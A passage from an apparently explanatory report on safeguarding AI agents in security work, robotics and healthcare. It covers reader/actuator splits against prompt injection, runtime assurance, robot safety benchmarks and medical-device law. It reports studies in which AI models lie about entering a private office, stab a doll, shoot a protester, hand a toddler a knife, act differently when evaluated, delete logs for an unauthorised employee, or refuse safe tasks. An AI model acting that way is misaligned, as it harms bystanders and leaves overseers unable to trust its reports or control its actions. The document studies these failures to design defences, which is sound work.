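A security agent needs a broad view of the organisation because it has to read logs from many systems to find an intruder. It also has to disable accounts, disconnect devices or change software to stop the intruder. Booth and colleagues include security agents among their possible test cases and note that the sensitivity of security data raises the risk.

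An office agent might receive a malicious email now and then, but a security agent may spend the whole day reading such emails, along with suspicious files and log entries that an intruder can partly control. An attacker can hide an instruction in that material with almost no effort.

The usual response is to divide the work between identities. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". A reader agent could search all the logs but change nothing. It would pass a structured request, such as "disconnect laptop LT-0412, alert 881", to an actuator that never receives the original email. The actuator would get a credential that works only for that laptop and expires after five minutes. An attacker who fooled the reader could still make it send a false request, but could not send free text to the actuator.

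The same guidance gives an example of what happens without this division. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch on all devices and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own rights cover both, even though the employee is not in the group allowed to delete logs. The overlap rule from the delegation example would block the log deletion. The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review every request to delete them.

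### When containment causes the outage

Even an accurate and loyal security agent can shut down the organisation it protects. Suppose an agent assesses 1,000 alerts a year about a hospital's login server, of which five are real intrusions. If it recognises all five and correctly dismisses 99 per cent of the harmless alerts, it would still disconnect the server by mistake about ten times a year. About two out of three disconnections would be mistakes, and the whole hospital would have almost one needless outage a month.

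Privileged security software has caused large outages without any AI agent. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike then said it would release such updates in stages. A team can apply the same idea to an agent's actions by letting it change a few machines and checking that they still work before it changes the next group.

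Containment can also lock out the staff who have to restore the system. If the agent disconnects the login server, they may be unable to sign in to reconnect it, and the authorisation server may be unable to issue new tokens. Short-lived credentials make this worse because existing ones expire while the system is down. The team therefore needs an emergency account that works without the login server, is held by named people, and is inaccessible to every agent.

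### Misuse limits inside the core

Some protections in the core, or in the developer's service around it, are meant to stop the public from using the model for attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and gave them access so that they could secure their own software. In June it released a model of the same class for general use. Anthropic's "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

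Developers have good reason to set misuse limits on a public model, because attackers can also use it. A hospital's policy engine cannot restrain an attacker who runs the model elsewhere, and only the developer can set a limit that applies to every customer.

Attackers and defenders often need the same thing. A defender may want a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is real or that a patch has fixed it, and the request can look identical to an attacker's. If the core refuses, the defender loses time, perhaps during an intrusion. The misuse limit also applies in the core's other domains, where a hospital engineer might trigger it by asking how malware could alter a pump.

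A security team may have tested its agent on a strong model, but the service may switch to a weaker one for the hardest requests, which could be the ones that matter most. The team should find out whether the service reports these switches, log which model handled each request, and test the agent on both models. It should also run its own defensive tasks to measure how often the core refuses or switches, and decide who takes over when it does.

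The laboratories have responded by varying the limits by customer. OpenAI, for example, gives approved defenders models with fewer refusals. This lets a hospital's security team work while the limits stay in place for the public. It also favours organisations that can complete the verification, though a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the help just as much.

Verified access makes separate identities more important. If a hospital's purchasing agent shares the security team's account, it may get the version of the core with fewer refusals, even though it reads email from strangers and does no defensive work. A stolen account would give an attacker the same version. The hospital should give verified access only to its security agents, run any exploits in an isolated test environment, and use the monitor to restrict exploits to systems it owns or has permission to test.

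### The six-agency rule and actual practice

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, co-authored with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Most of the advice would fit any careful deployment: separate keys for each agent, access rights that expire, human approval for high-impact actions and a gradual increase in autonomy. In one sentence, the agencies go much further and say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

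The agencies leave some doubt about how strictly they mean this. The guidance recommends starting with low-risk work and expanding after evaluation, and MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* also presents such work as a starting point before more critical uses. The guidance also calls for approval by several agents and a person before high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if nobody used agents for them. But the sentence has no time limit, and it was still in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) in an edition last modified in September.

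Companies and governments are already going beyond the strict version. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Among the products described earlier, ChatGPT for Healthcare connects to patient records and Claude Security looks for flaws in private code, and both kinds of data are sensitive. NIST, another part of the US government, is considering a demonstration of security agents. These examples show that many sellers and some public bodies expect agents to work on sensitive systems, but not how often organisations let them act there without approval.

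The case for the strict rule is that people can prove little about agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that small differences in wording can change test results, that tests capture only part of real conditions, and that models may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them. An organisation that cannot estimate the risk of giving an agent a sensitive task has good reason not to do so, and the agencies suggest that simplifying or dropping a repetitive task may be safer than automating it. Their caution gained support in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. A later section covers this incident.

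One objection to the rule is that security work is sensitive almost by definition, so following it strictly would leave defenders without agents while attackers use them freely. Waiting can also be more dangerous than acting, for example when an intruder is on the login server. The rule is also based on the task, although the danger depends largely on what the agent can access. The agencies themselves give the example of a calendar assistant, which sounds harmless but may be able to read every meeting in the company.

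The strict rule is a sound default for actions that an agent takes without approval, especially while an organisation lacks separate identities, expiring credentials and reliable logs. It is too restrictive when an agent only reads data or gives advice. A hospital could reasonably let an agent search its security logs, disconnect ordinary laptops without approval and only recommend action on the login server. The log search alone would depart from the guidance, because the logs are sensitive. The hospital's head of security should record the decision to allow this arrangement, the reasons and evidence for it, and the conditions for revoking the agent's access.

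## Robots: keeping physical motion safe

Narrow permissions limit which machines an agent can reach, but a robot that is allowed to move can still hurt someone while carrying out an ordinary request. "Go to the shelf" may be safe in an empty aisle and dangerous two seconds later, when someone steps into it. If a policy engine approves the request before the robot moves, that one approval covers the whole movement, even though the danger changes with the robot's speed, force and distance from people.

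In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that letting go of a cup may be safe when a robot arm starts moving but unsafe by the time it arrives. Their system checks again just before the gripper opens.

### Sensible instructions and safe movements

A team has to establish both that an instruction makes sense in the scene and that the movement stays within physical limits. Zhu and colleagues observed that an arm can follow a path without hitting anything and still put a phone into a bowl of water. A robot can also bring a nurse the right instrument but hit the nurse with its elbow on the way. *GuardianBench* (2026) also distinguishes the two problems, noting that methods that constrain motion do not measure whether an ordinary instruction has become dangerous in a particular scene.

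Judging whether an instruction is safe usually takes a model, because nobody can list every dangerous combination of objects. Fixed logic can enforce limits on motion, since speed and distance are numbers. But the right limits also depend on what the robot is holding. A contact force limit set for a blunt gripper won't prevent injury if the gripper holds a knife, so the monitor needs reliable information about the object or has to assume it is dangerous.

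### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance lets a complex controller drive the robot until the robot is about to leave its safe limits, then switches to a simple, trusted controller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this kind of design because they consider it infeasible, for now, to understand AI components well enough to rule out faults. With simpler guards around the AI, a team can have strong assurance in the whole system while assuming little about the AI.

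1. The complex controller proposes a movement. In a robot with a general agent core, a language model typically makes the plan and a motion model turns it into joint commands.
2. The monitor reads the robot's speed and its distance from people, many times a second, from sensors that the complex controller cannot alter.
3. The monitor tests the switching condition: if the robot followed this command until the next check, could the fallback still keep everyone safe?
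4. If so, the command goes to the motors. If not, the trusted fallback takes over and brakes, backs away or holds still.
5. The complex controller regains control only when there is some margin to spare, which stops the robot from flicking between the two. After a serious event, a person should have to reset it.

The condition has to trigger while the robot still has enough time and space to stop. The monitor also has to check the assumptions behind its calculation. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a car industry standard under which a system should detect that it has left its operational design domain and fall back safely. A robot could leave that domain because of a wet floor, a dirty sensor or a load heavier than its brakes can handle.

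### A stopping distance in numbers

Suppose a wheeled robot and a person move towards each other, the robot at 1.5 metres per second and the person at 1.6 metres per second, a common design figure for walking speed. The monitor and brakes take 0.3 seconds to react. The robot then slows by 3 metres per second every second, so it stops after another 0.5 seconds.

| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Metres |
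|---|---|---|
| Robot moves before braking starts | 1.5 × 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Robot brakes | 1.5² ÷ (2 × 3) | 0.38 |
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.3 + 0.5) | 1.28 |
| Allowance for measurement error | Chosen by the designer | 0.20 |
| Total | | 2.3 |

At full speed, the fallback must take over when the person is still 2.3 metres away. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot needs only 1.1 metres, so if someone is two metres away, the trip to the shelf is acceptable at this lower speed but not at full speed. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the distance needed at full speed grows to 3.5 metres.

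Delay matters even more. With a three-second delay, the low end of what Berman and colleagues measured for language models, the robot would need 10.7 metres. A language model is therefore too slow to be the monitor for a robot that works near people, however accurate its judgements are.

### Control barrier functions

Switching to a fallback can be abrupt. A control barrier function is a mathematical tool for adjusting the robot's commands gradually instead. Engineers define a number h that measures the remaining safety margin, so that the robot is within its limits as long as h is zero or more. Every command must then satisfy:

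dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small. If the condition always holds, the margin never falls below zero. Software checks commands many times a second and replaces any that break the condition with the nearest command that satisfies it.

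Suppose the robot must stay half a metre from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance in metres and v the robot's speed, then h = d − 0.5, and the condition becomes:

v ≤ α × (d − 0.5)

With α set to 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1.5 metres per second from two metres away, 0.5 from one metre and 0.1 from 60 centimetres. It slows smoothly without anyone programming a stop.

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the margin shrinks at their combined speed of 3.1 metres per second. The robot must start slowing when the person is 3.6 metres away, and at first it would have to brake at 3.1 metres per second squared. It can brake at only 3, so the guarantee fails. Lowering α to 0.9 solves this because the robot then starts slowing at 3.9 metres and needs to brake at only 2.8. The formula also doesn't account for the 0.3-second delay, in which the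 two could get 0.93 metres closer, so the designer has to add that distance to the half metre.

Even a correct formula cannot stop a person from walking into a stationary robot. The formula also depends entirely on the measured distance, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider perception the hardest part of such designs. In many settings, the guard itself needs machine learning to recognise what is around it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest surrounding such guards with simpler or different ones, down to a layer that engineers can verify by conventional means.

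In a factory, that layer can be a laser scanner that treats every object it detects as a person. In a crowded kitchen, the same scanner would keep the robot stopped, so a home robot has to rely more on telling a child from a chair.

### Why cutting the power does not make a humanoid safe

A wheeled robot with good brakes stays where it is when it loses power, but a standing humanoid falls. If we model the humanoid as a rigid pole with its weight 0.9 metres above the ankles, a two-degree lean when the motors stop grows to about 27 degrees after one second. A real robot may fall sooner because its knees buckle.

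The fallback for a humanoid is therefore another balancing controller. It might widen the robot's stance, put down the load, make the robot kneel and only then cut the power. Such a controller is much harder to verify than a spring-loaded brake, and it fails if the battery or a leg motor fails, so people have to stay outside the area where the robot could fall. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, this adds roughly 1.7 metres to the stopping distance in every direction.

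Pressing the emergency button should likewise start the controlled descent, and staff should know that the robot will keep moving for a moment afterwards.

### Google DeepMind's safety material

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini Robotics models, has built several tests of physical common sense. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues test whether models know, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child should not get hot coffee. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model analyses a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

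A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the reasoning model that supervises a robot's motion model. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can also stop a robot when someone comes too close.

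In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5 to test resistance to deliberate manipulation. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives a score of 99.5 per cent for the general model Gemini 4 Argon. At that rate, one attack in 200 succeeds, and an attacker may be able to try repeatedly.

Google DeepMind does not present its models as safety devices. It says an earlier model's ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of the newer model, forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transport and anything where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Read strictly, that rules out relying on the model to protect people from any robot strong enough to hurt them. A factory that uses the model needs a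 separate system to stop the robot.

### Independent tests

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes early results on SafeAgentBench, a set of 750 tasks. The most cautious of the eight agents rejected only 10 per cent of openly hazardous instructions.

AI models controlling real robots still refused few explicit orders to do harm in September 2026. In the RoboHarm test, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 controlled two-armed robots and received five deliberately hazardous tasks. They gave 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*). GPT-6 Astra stabbed a doll 17 times (Leong, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*). Nobody should therefore count on a refusal, although stabbing a doll does not prove that the model would stab a person.

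Most accidents would start with a harmless request. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) built eleven such tasks, each with a hazard in the scene. In one, a user asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. Alt gave six models the same information in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. When a model declined, a scripted operator urged it to go ahead up to three times.

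| Model | Unsafe actions in chat | Unsafe actions with the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| All six models | 14% | 47% |

The other three models showed no measurable increase. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10 per cent in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 per cent. DeepSeek's model was as safe as the GPT models in chat, so a buyer who tested them only in chat would have missed the difference.

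In 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes, the model's output had flagged the hazard before the model went ahead with the action. With a robot under continuous control, the share was 55 per cent, partly because Alt had less of the model's output to examine. The models also gave way to the operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. A robot may log a warning and still not stop, so the domain layer should treat any such warning as a reason to halt the robot and call a person.

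*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always safe in text but much less so when controlling a simulated robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office despite knowing or suspecting that it had. The researchers chose scenarios that would expose failures, so these figures are not accident rates. Because an agent can give a false account of where it went, investigators also need the robot's position records.

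Models also differ in what they do with dangerous equipment. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) simulated an armed delivery robot. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance, while three other models never shot anyone. A robot that only makes deliveries doesn't need a gun, and removing it prevents shootings whichever model controls the robot.

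### Reducing harm from bad instructions

Training a robot's motion model to refuse unsafe instructions can help, because skills learned on safe tasks, such as pouring, carry over to dangerous ones. *HazardArena* (2026) tested this on a real robot arm, with 100 trials per condition. After training on safe tasks alone, the robot completed 39.6 per cent of matching unsafe instructions, such as mixing cleaning products. Adding examples of refusal cut this to 0.4 per cent, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same.

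Checks outside the model can also help. Zhu and colleagues put three gates around the planner. One checks the instruction, another checks each proposed action, and the last checks any action that opens the gripper or pours something. Each gate is a neural guardrail, a fast model that compares the request with current camera images. The researchers tested the gates on 92 simulated tasks, running each three times, and on 13 tasks with a physical arm.

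| Planner | Harmful simulated runs, without and with the gates and policy | Harmful physical runs out of 13, without and with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 → 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 → 5 |

"Harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The gates and a shared written safety policy also slightly raised the share of tasks that GPT-6 Astra completed safely. But after only 13 runs without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the physical results support further trials but not using the robots beside people.

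Some of the remaining harm came from how the models moved the arm, not from their judgement. Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and the robot's own camera, and GPT-6 Luna moved the arm so unpredictably that the researchers kept the model off the physical robot. Robots need limits on motion to guard against such failures.

Caution can also make a robot less useful. With people present, none of the four better planners could safely move a cleaver around a hand or pass someone a small knife on the physical robot. Most declined or never finished. Such a robot would be no use to a surgical team that needs instruments, so tests should count both harm and failures to help.

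*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) takes 91 hazardous household scenes from safety standards and insurance surveys and adds 12 harmless ones to catch needless refusals. A team can build its own tests the same way, but they should use the robot's actual cameras and controls. *CAPSafe* (2026) found that strong models detect unsafe actions accurately, but its simulator described the scene to them in text, so it did not test perception.

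### Standards and law for robots

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker supplies it, and part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the load and the workplace. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements and incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, including limits on contact force and pressure. A stop function under this standard still needs an adequate performance level or safety integrity level. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobile robots.

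ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation, so manufacturers had no finished version to certify a humanoid against. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. The draft does not cover robots used in homes or medicine, or robots carrying dangerous loads such as acids. A second part, on integrating the robots into a workplace, will follow.

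The EU Machinery Regulation is legally binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers the whole machine, including its software. Manufacturers must get an outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A learned model that a robot depends on to detect people and stop may fall under this rule, although it is unclear whether a model that no longer learns after delivery counts as self-evolving. A language model that only plans tasks, with a conventional system to stop the robot, is less likely to fall under the rule.

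| Rule | What it covers in a robot with a general agent core | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | The arm, its stop functions, contact limits and workplace | Travel around the site; whether the core's plan is sensible |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Balance and movement of self-balancing industrial robots | Integration, homes, hospitals; whether the core's plan is sensible |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The whole machine, including learned components with a safety function | How to show that a language model's judgement is good enough |

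Even after publication, ISO 25785-1 would not cover a humanoid that carries linen around a hospital ward, because the draft covers only workplaces that restrict access, and the public can enter a ward. The manufacturer would still have to meet the regulation's safety requirements in the EU, and would need its own argument, with evidence, that the robot will not fall on a patient.

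## Healthcare: clinical judgement and medical device rules

Whether a drug still suits a patient depends on facts that may be scattered across the patient's record or missing from it, so fixed logic resolves fewer safety questions in a hospital than it does for a moving robot.

### Five levels of clinical task

The table sorts an agent's clinical work by how directly a mistake reaches the patient.

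| Task | Typical serious mistake | What fixed logic can check | What needs a clinician | Where approval belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | A false statement enters the record | Patient's identity, required fields, valid codes | Whether the text describes this patient correctly | Before the document leaves; trained staff can approve routine forms |
| Retrieving records | The summary omits an allergy | Access rights, consent to sharing, whether every source replied | Whether anything important is missing | When a clinician relies on the summary, by opening the original entries |
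| Ordering tests | Nobody orders a test the patient needs | Identity, duplicate orders, kidney function before some scans | Whether the test answers the clinical question | Before the order; a standing protocol can cover simple blood tests |
| Advising on treatment | A plausible plan lacks a dose or a warning | Dose range, known interactions, presence of a monitoring plan | Whether the plan fits the patient's condition and wishes | Before anyone acts on the advice |
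| Prescribing | The patient gets a harmful drug, or one that is no longer right | Identity, allergies, dose range, interactions, age of test results | Whether the patient should take the drug at all | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription |

Fixed logic can confirm that a consent form is on file, but not that the patient understood it. An allergy check works only if someone recorded the allergy. These gaps help explain why Hong and colleagues found that a smaller share of requirements was enforceable in medicine than in customer service or cars.

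### What agents get wrong in medical records

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists into tasks for an agent. Each task uses a patient's de-identified record, which the agent accesses through the same kind of interface that commercial record systems use. The agent has to find the relevant results, interpret them, place orders and write a note, and completing a task takes 27 tool calls on average. Software checks whether the right orders exist, and a language model grades much of the reasoning and writing.

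GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46 per cent of the tasks in a single attempt. It completed 28 per cent in all three attempts and 57 per cent in at least one. It therefore succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for almost three tasks in ten, so a hospital that tried each case once could easily misjudge the agent.

An agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it, and the tasks have an average of 6.7 checkpoints. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed 89 per cent of them would complete about 46 per cent of the tasks. Newer models would probably score higher.

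The types of error matter more for the design of safeguards than the overall score. For GPT-5.5, clinical reasoning accounted for 42.5 per cent of failed checkpoints, documentation for 28.1 per cent, carrying out actions for 19.4 per cent and retrieving data for 10 per cent. Liu and colleagues found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agent was broadly right but left out a dose, a plan for monitoring the patient or a safety warning. When it failed to carry out an action, it had usually recommended the right order in its note but never placed it, so a doctor who read the note might assume, for example, that a scan had been booked.

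A policy engine cannot catch this mistake by checking requests, because the agent never makes a request. The hospital needs a second kind of check at the end of the task that compares the note with the orders in the system. A model would have to extract the recommended orders from the text, but ordinary code could then look for each one in the system.

### Do clinicians catch the mistakes?

A doctor's approval protects the patient only if the doctor notices what is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that when 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then with a language model's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

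Citations made the physicians trust both good and bad advice more. When they judged that a source cited by the model supported its answer, the share who adopted correct advice rose from 34 to 77 per cent, but the share who resisted incorrect advice fell from 92 to 35 per cent. Some may have judged a source supportive because they already believed the answer. Even so, a hospital cannot assume that adding references to an agent's drafts will help doctors find errors in them.

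Suppose an agent drafts 100 orders a day and three are wrong. If doctors caught 92 per cent of the wrong orders, about one would get through every four days. If they caught 35 per cent, about two would get through every day. These figures only illustrate the possible range, because approving orders is a different task from answering questions.

Other trials support this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites two randomised trials in which physicians did better with AI than without it, but not reliably better than the AI alone. A good model can even make human checking worse because people are more likely to accept errors from a system that is usually right, as *First, do NOHARM* (2025) points out.

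An approval step therefore needs its own design and testing. For high-risk decisions, doctors can record their own choice before they see the agent's. This takes longer, so it would not suit every repeat blood test. The approval screen should show dated allergies and recent results taken directly from the record system, because a summary by the agent may repeat the omission that the doctor is supposed to catch.

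The hospital should also measure what share of errors its doctors catch. It can do this by adding drafts with planted mistakes to the review queue and blocking those drafts from reaching a pharmacy. The rate at which doctors reject ordinary drafts is a poor substitute, because a doctor who rejects nothing may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. If the catch rate falls as the queue grows, the hospital has to limit the queue or hire more reviewers.

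Patients are less able than doctors to spot an agent's mistakes, and they also choose what to tell it. In a University of Oxford experiment published in 2025, researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than people without them. The models are now old, but the result is a reason to test patient-facing agents with real users.

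### An AI that renews prescriptions

Utah has gone furthest in letting an AI act on prescriptions. In January 2026 it began a pilot with the company Doctronic. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a safety contract. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the process. A patient chooses from about 190 drugs, answers some questions and pays $4. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its rules call for a clinician.

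Reviewing a prescription after it has been issued is an audit rather than an approval. It can reveal a pattern of mistakes and protect later patients, but the first patient may already have taken the drug.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28 per cent, and the physicians considered 31 per cent of those decisions too cautious. The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review.

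The company also publicises a 97 per cent agreement rate, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The first physician's approval rate, 91 per cent, is the better estimate of agreement with one doctor.

Later data are less reassuring. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with it on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. Doctronic has reported no adverse events, but even 600 renewals without harm would be compatible with a true harm rate of about one in 200, at 95 per cent confidence. Physicians were also checking requests during the first phase, so the absence of harm is partly due to their checks.

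The main dispute is about which patient data the AI can access. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a pharmacy dispensing record with a full patient record. The dispensing record lists the drugs the patient collected, but does not reliably include recent blood tests, new kidney disease or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. Critics writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, argue that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

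The state replies that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own file. The memorandum also cites an estimate that 22 per cent of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and without an AI renewal they may go without the drug. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records. It also conceded that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist can draw on a conversation with the patient.

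The memorandum proposes stricter rules for some drugs. Its proposal for the blood thinner apixaban could be simplified as follows:

```
Renew without a physician only if:
  - current laboratory results are on file
  - the scheduled physician visits have taken place
  - the patient answers "no" to every question about bleeding,
    signs of bleeding in the brain, new interacting drugs
    and recent or planned procedures
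Otherwise: send the request to a physician
```

Software can apply every line, but the last condition depends on the patient's understanding. A patient may not know that black stools can be a sign of bleeding, or that ibuprofen counts as an interacting drug. The visits, after about 90 days and then twice a year, let a physician ask again and decide whether the patient still needs the drug.

Some drugs are unsuited to any such rule. The Office proposed removing flecainide (a drug for irregular heartbeats) and similar drugs from the list, and forbidding the AI to renew short courses of steroids. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that a drug for irregular heartbeats had come off the list.

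The state also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed dropping both terms for renewals. Without that change, a patient could have good evidence that a renewal was wrong but little chance of compensation. Any hospital that relied on a supplier's agent under similar terms would face the same problem.

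Doctors had little part in starting the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension. The state set up a joint working group with the board and continued the pilot. In October it approved three more pilots, for first acne prescriptions, further prescription refills, and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne service goes beyond renewal because no clinician has previously chosen the drug. It begins under physician oversight, with three stages of review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

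### When software becomes a medical device

Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Under federal law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which generally include software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker's advertising and the software's functions both count as evidence of that intent.

Congress exempted some software for clinicians in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the guidance on this exemption that the FDA revised in January 2026. Software has to meet all four conditions in the law:

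1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

An agent that suggests a treatment to a doctor and shows its reasons may qualify for the exemption. On a plain reading, the exemption does not cover an agent that sends the prescription itself, which does more than recommend, or a service that deals directly with patients, which has no professional to review its reasons. The FDA may not act, however. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah.

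The fourth condition also assumes that users are less likely to rely blindly on advice when they can see its basis. The physician study calls this into question, because physicians resisted wrong advice less often when a source seemed to support it. An agent could therefore satisfy the condition and still mislead its users.

The FDA's January guidance makes some decision support software easier to sell. The agency will relax enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Lawyers at Covington (2026) do not consider this a fundamental shift, since most existing policies remain. The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as support for AI, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically mention AI.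 It therefore contains no special rules for agents. The FDA discussed generative AI with outside advisers in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when the subject was mental health.

### One intended use, or hundreds

Device law assumes that a product has a stated purpose to test it against. A blood glucose meter, for example, measures glucose, and its maker can compare the readings with a laboratory's. But the same agent core may write an appeal to an insurer and then suggest an insulin dose, with no change to the model. Its developer may describe it as a general assistant, while a hospital's instructions turn it into a dosing tool.

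One workable approach is to treat a single narrow application as the device, such as one that suggests insulin doses to hospital doctors for adults with type 2 diabetes. The device would include a named version of the core, the instructions, the data connections and the checks at the tool boundary. Its maker could test that combination and block other requests. The device would lack some of the flexibility that made the general agent attractive, and a doctor could still ask the hospital's ordinary assistant the same question.

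New versions of the core make the problem harder, because a change to a device can require a new review. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes that the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that each new version must achieve;
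- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control the risks.

The maker can then introduce a change that follows the plan without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. For the insulin tool, the plan might let the maker retrain a component on newer records if the retrained version does not make dangerous errors more often than the old one on a fixed set of cases and does not perform worse for patients with kidney disease.

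Replacing the core fits this arrangement less well. The maker of the insulin tool may not know what the laboratory changed, and so cannot describe it in advance. A new core may also fail in ways the old tests don't cover. A plan could still include a core update if the laboratory's terms let the maker keep the old version running during the tests and return to it afterwards.

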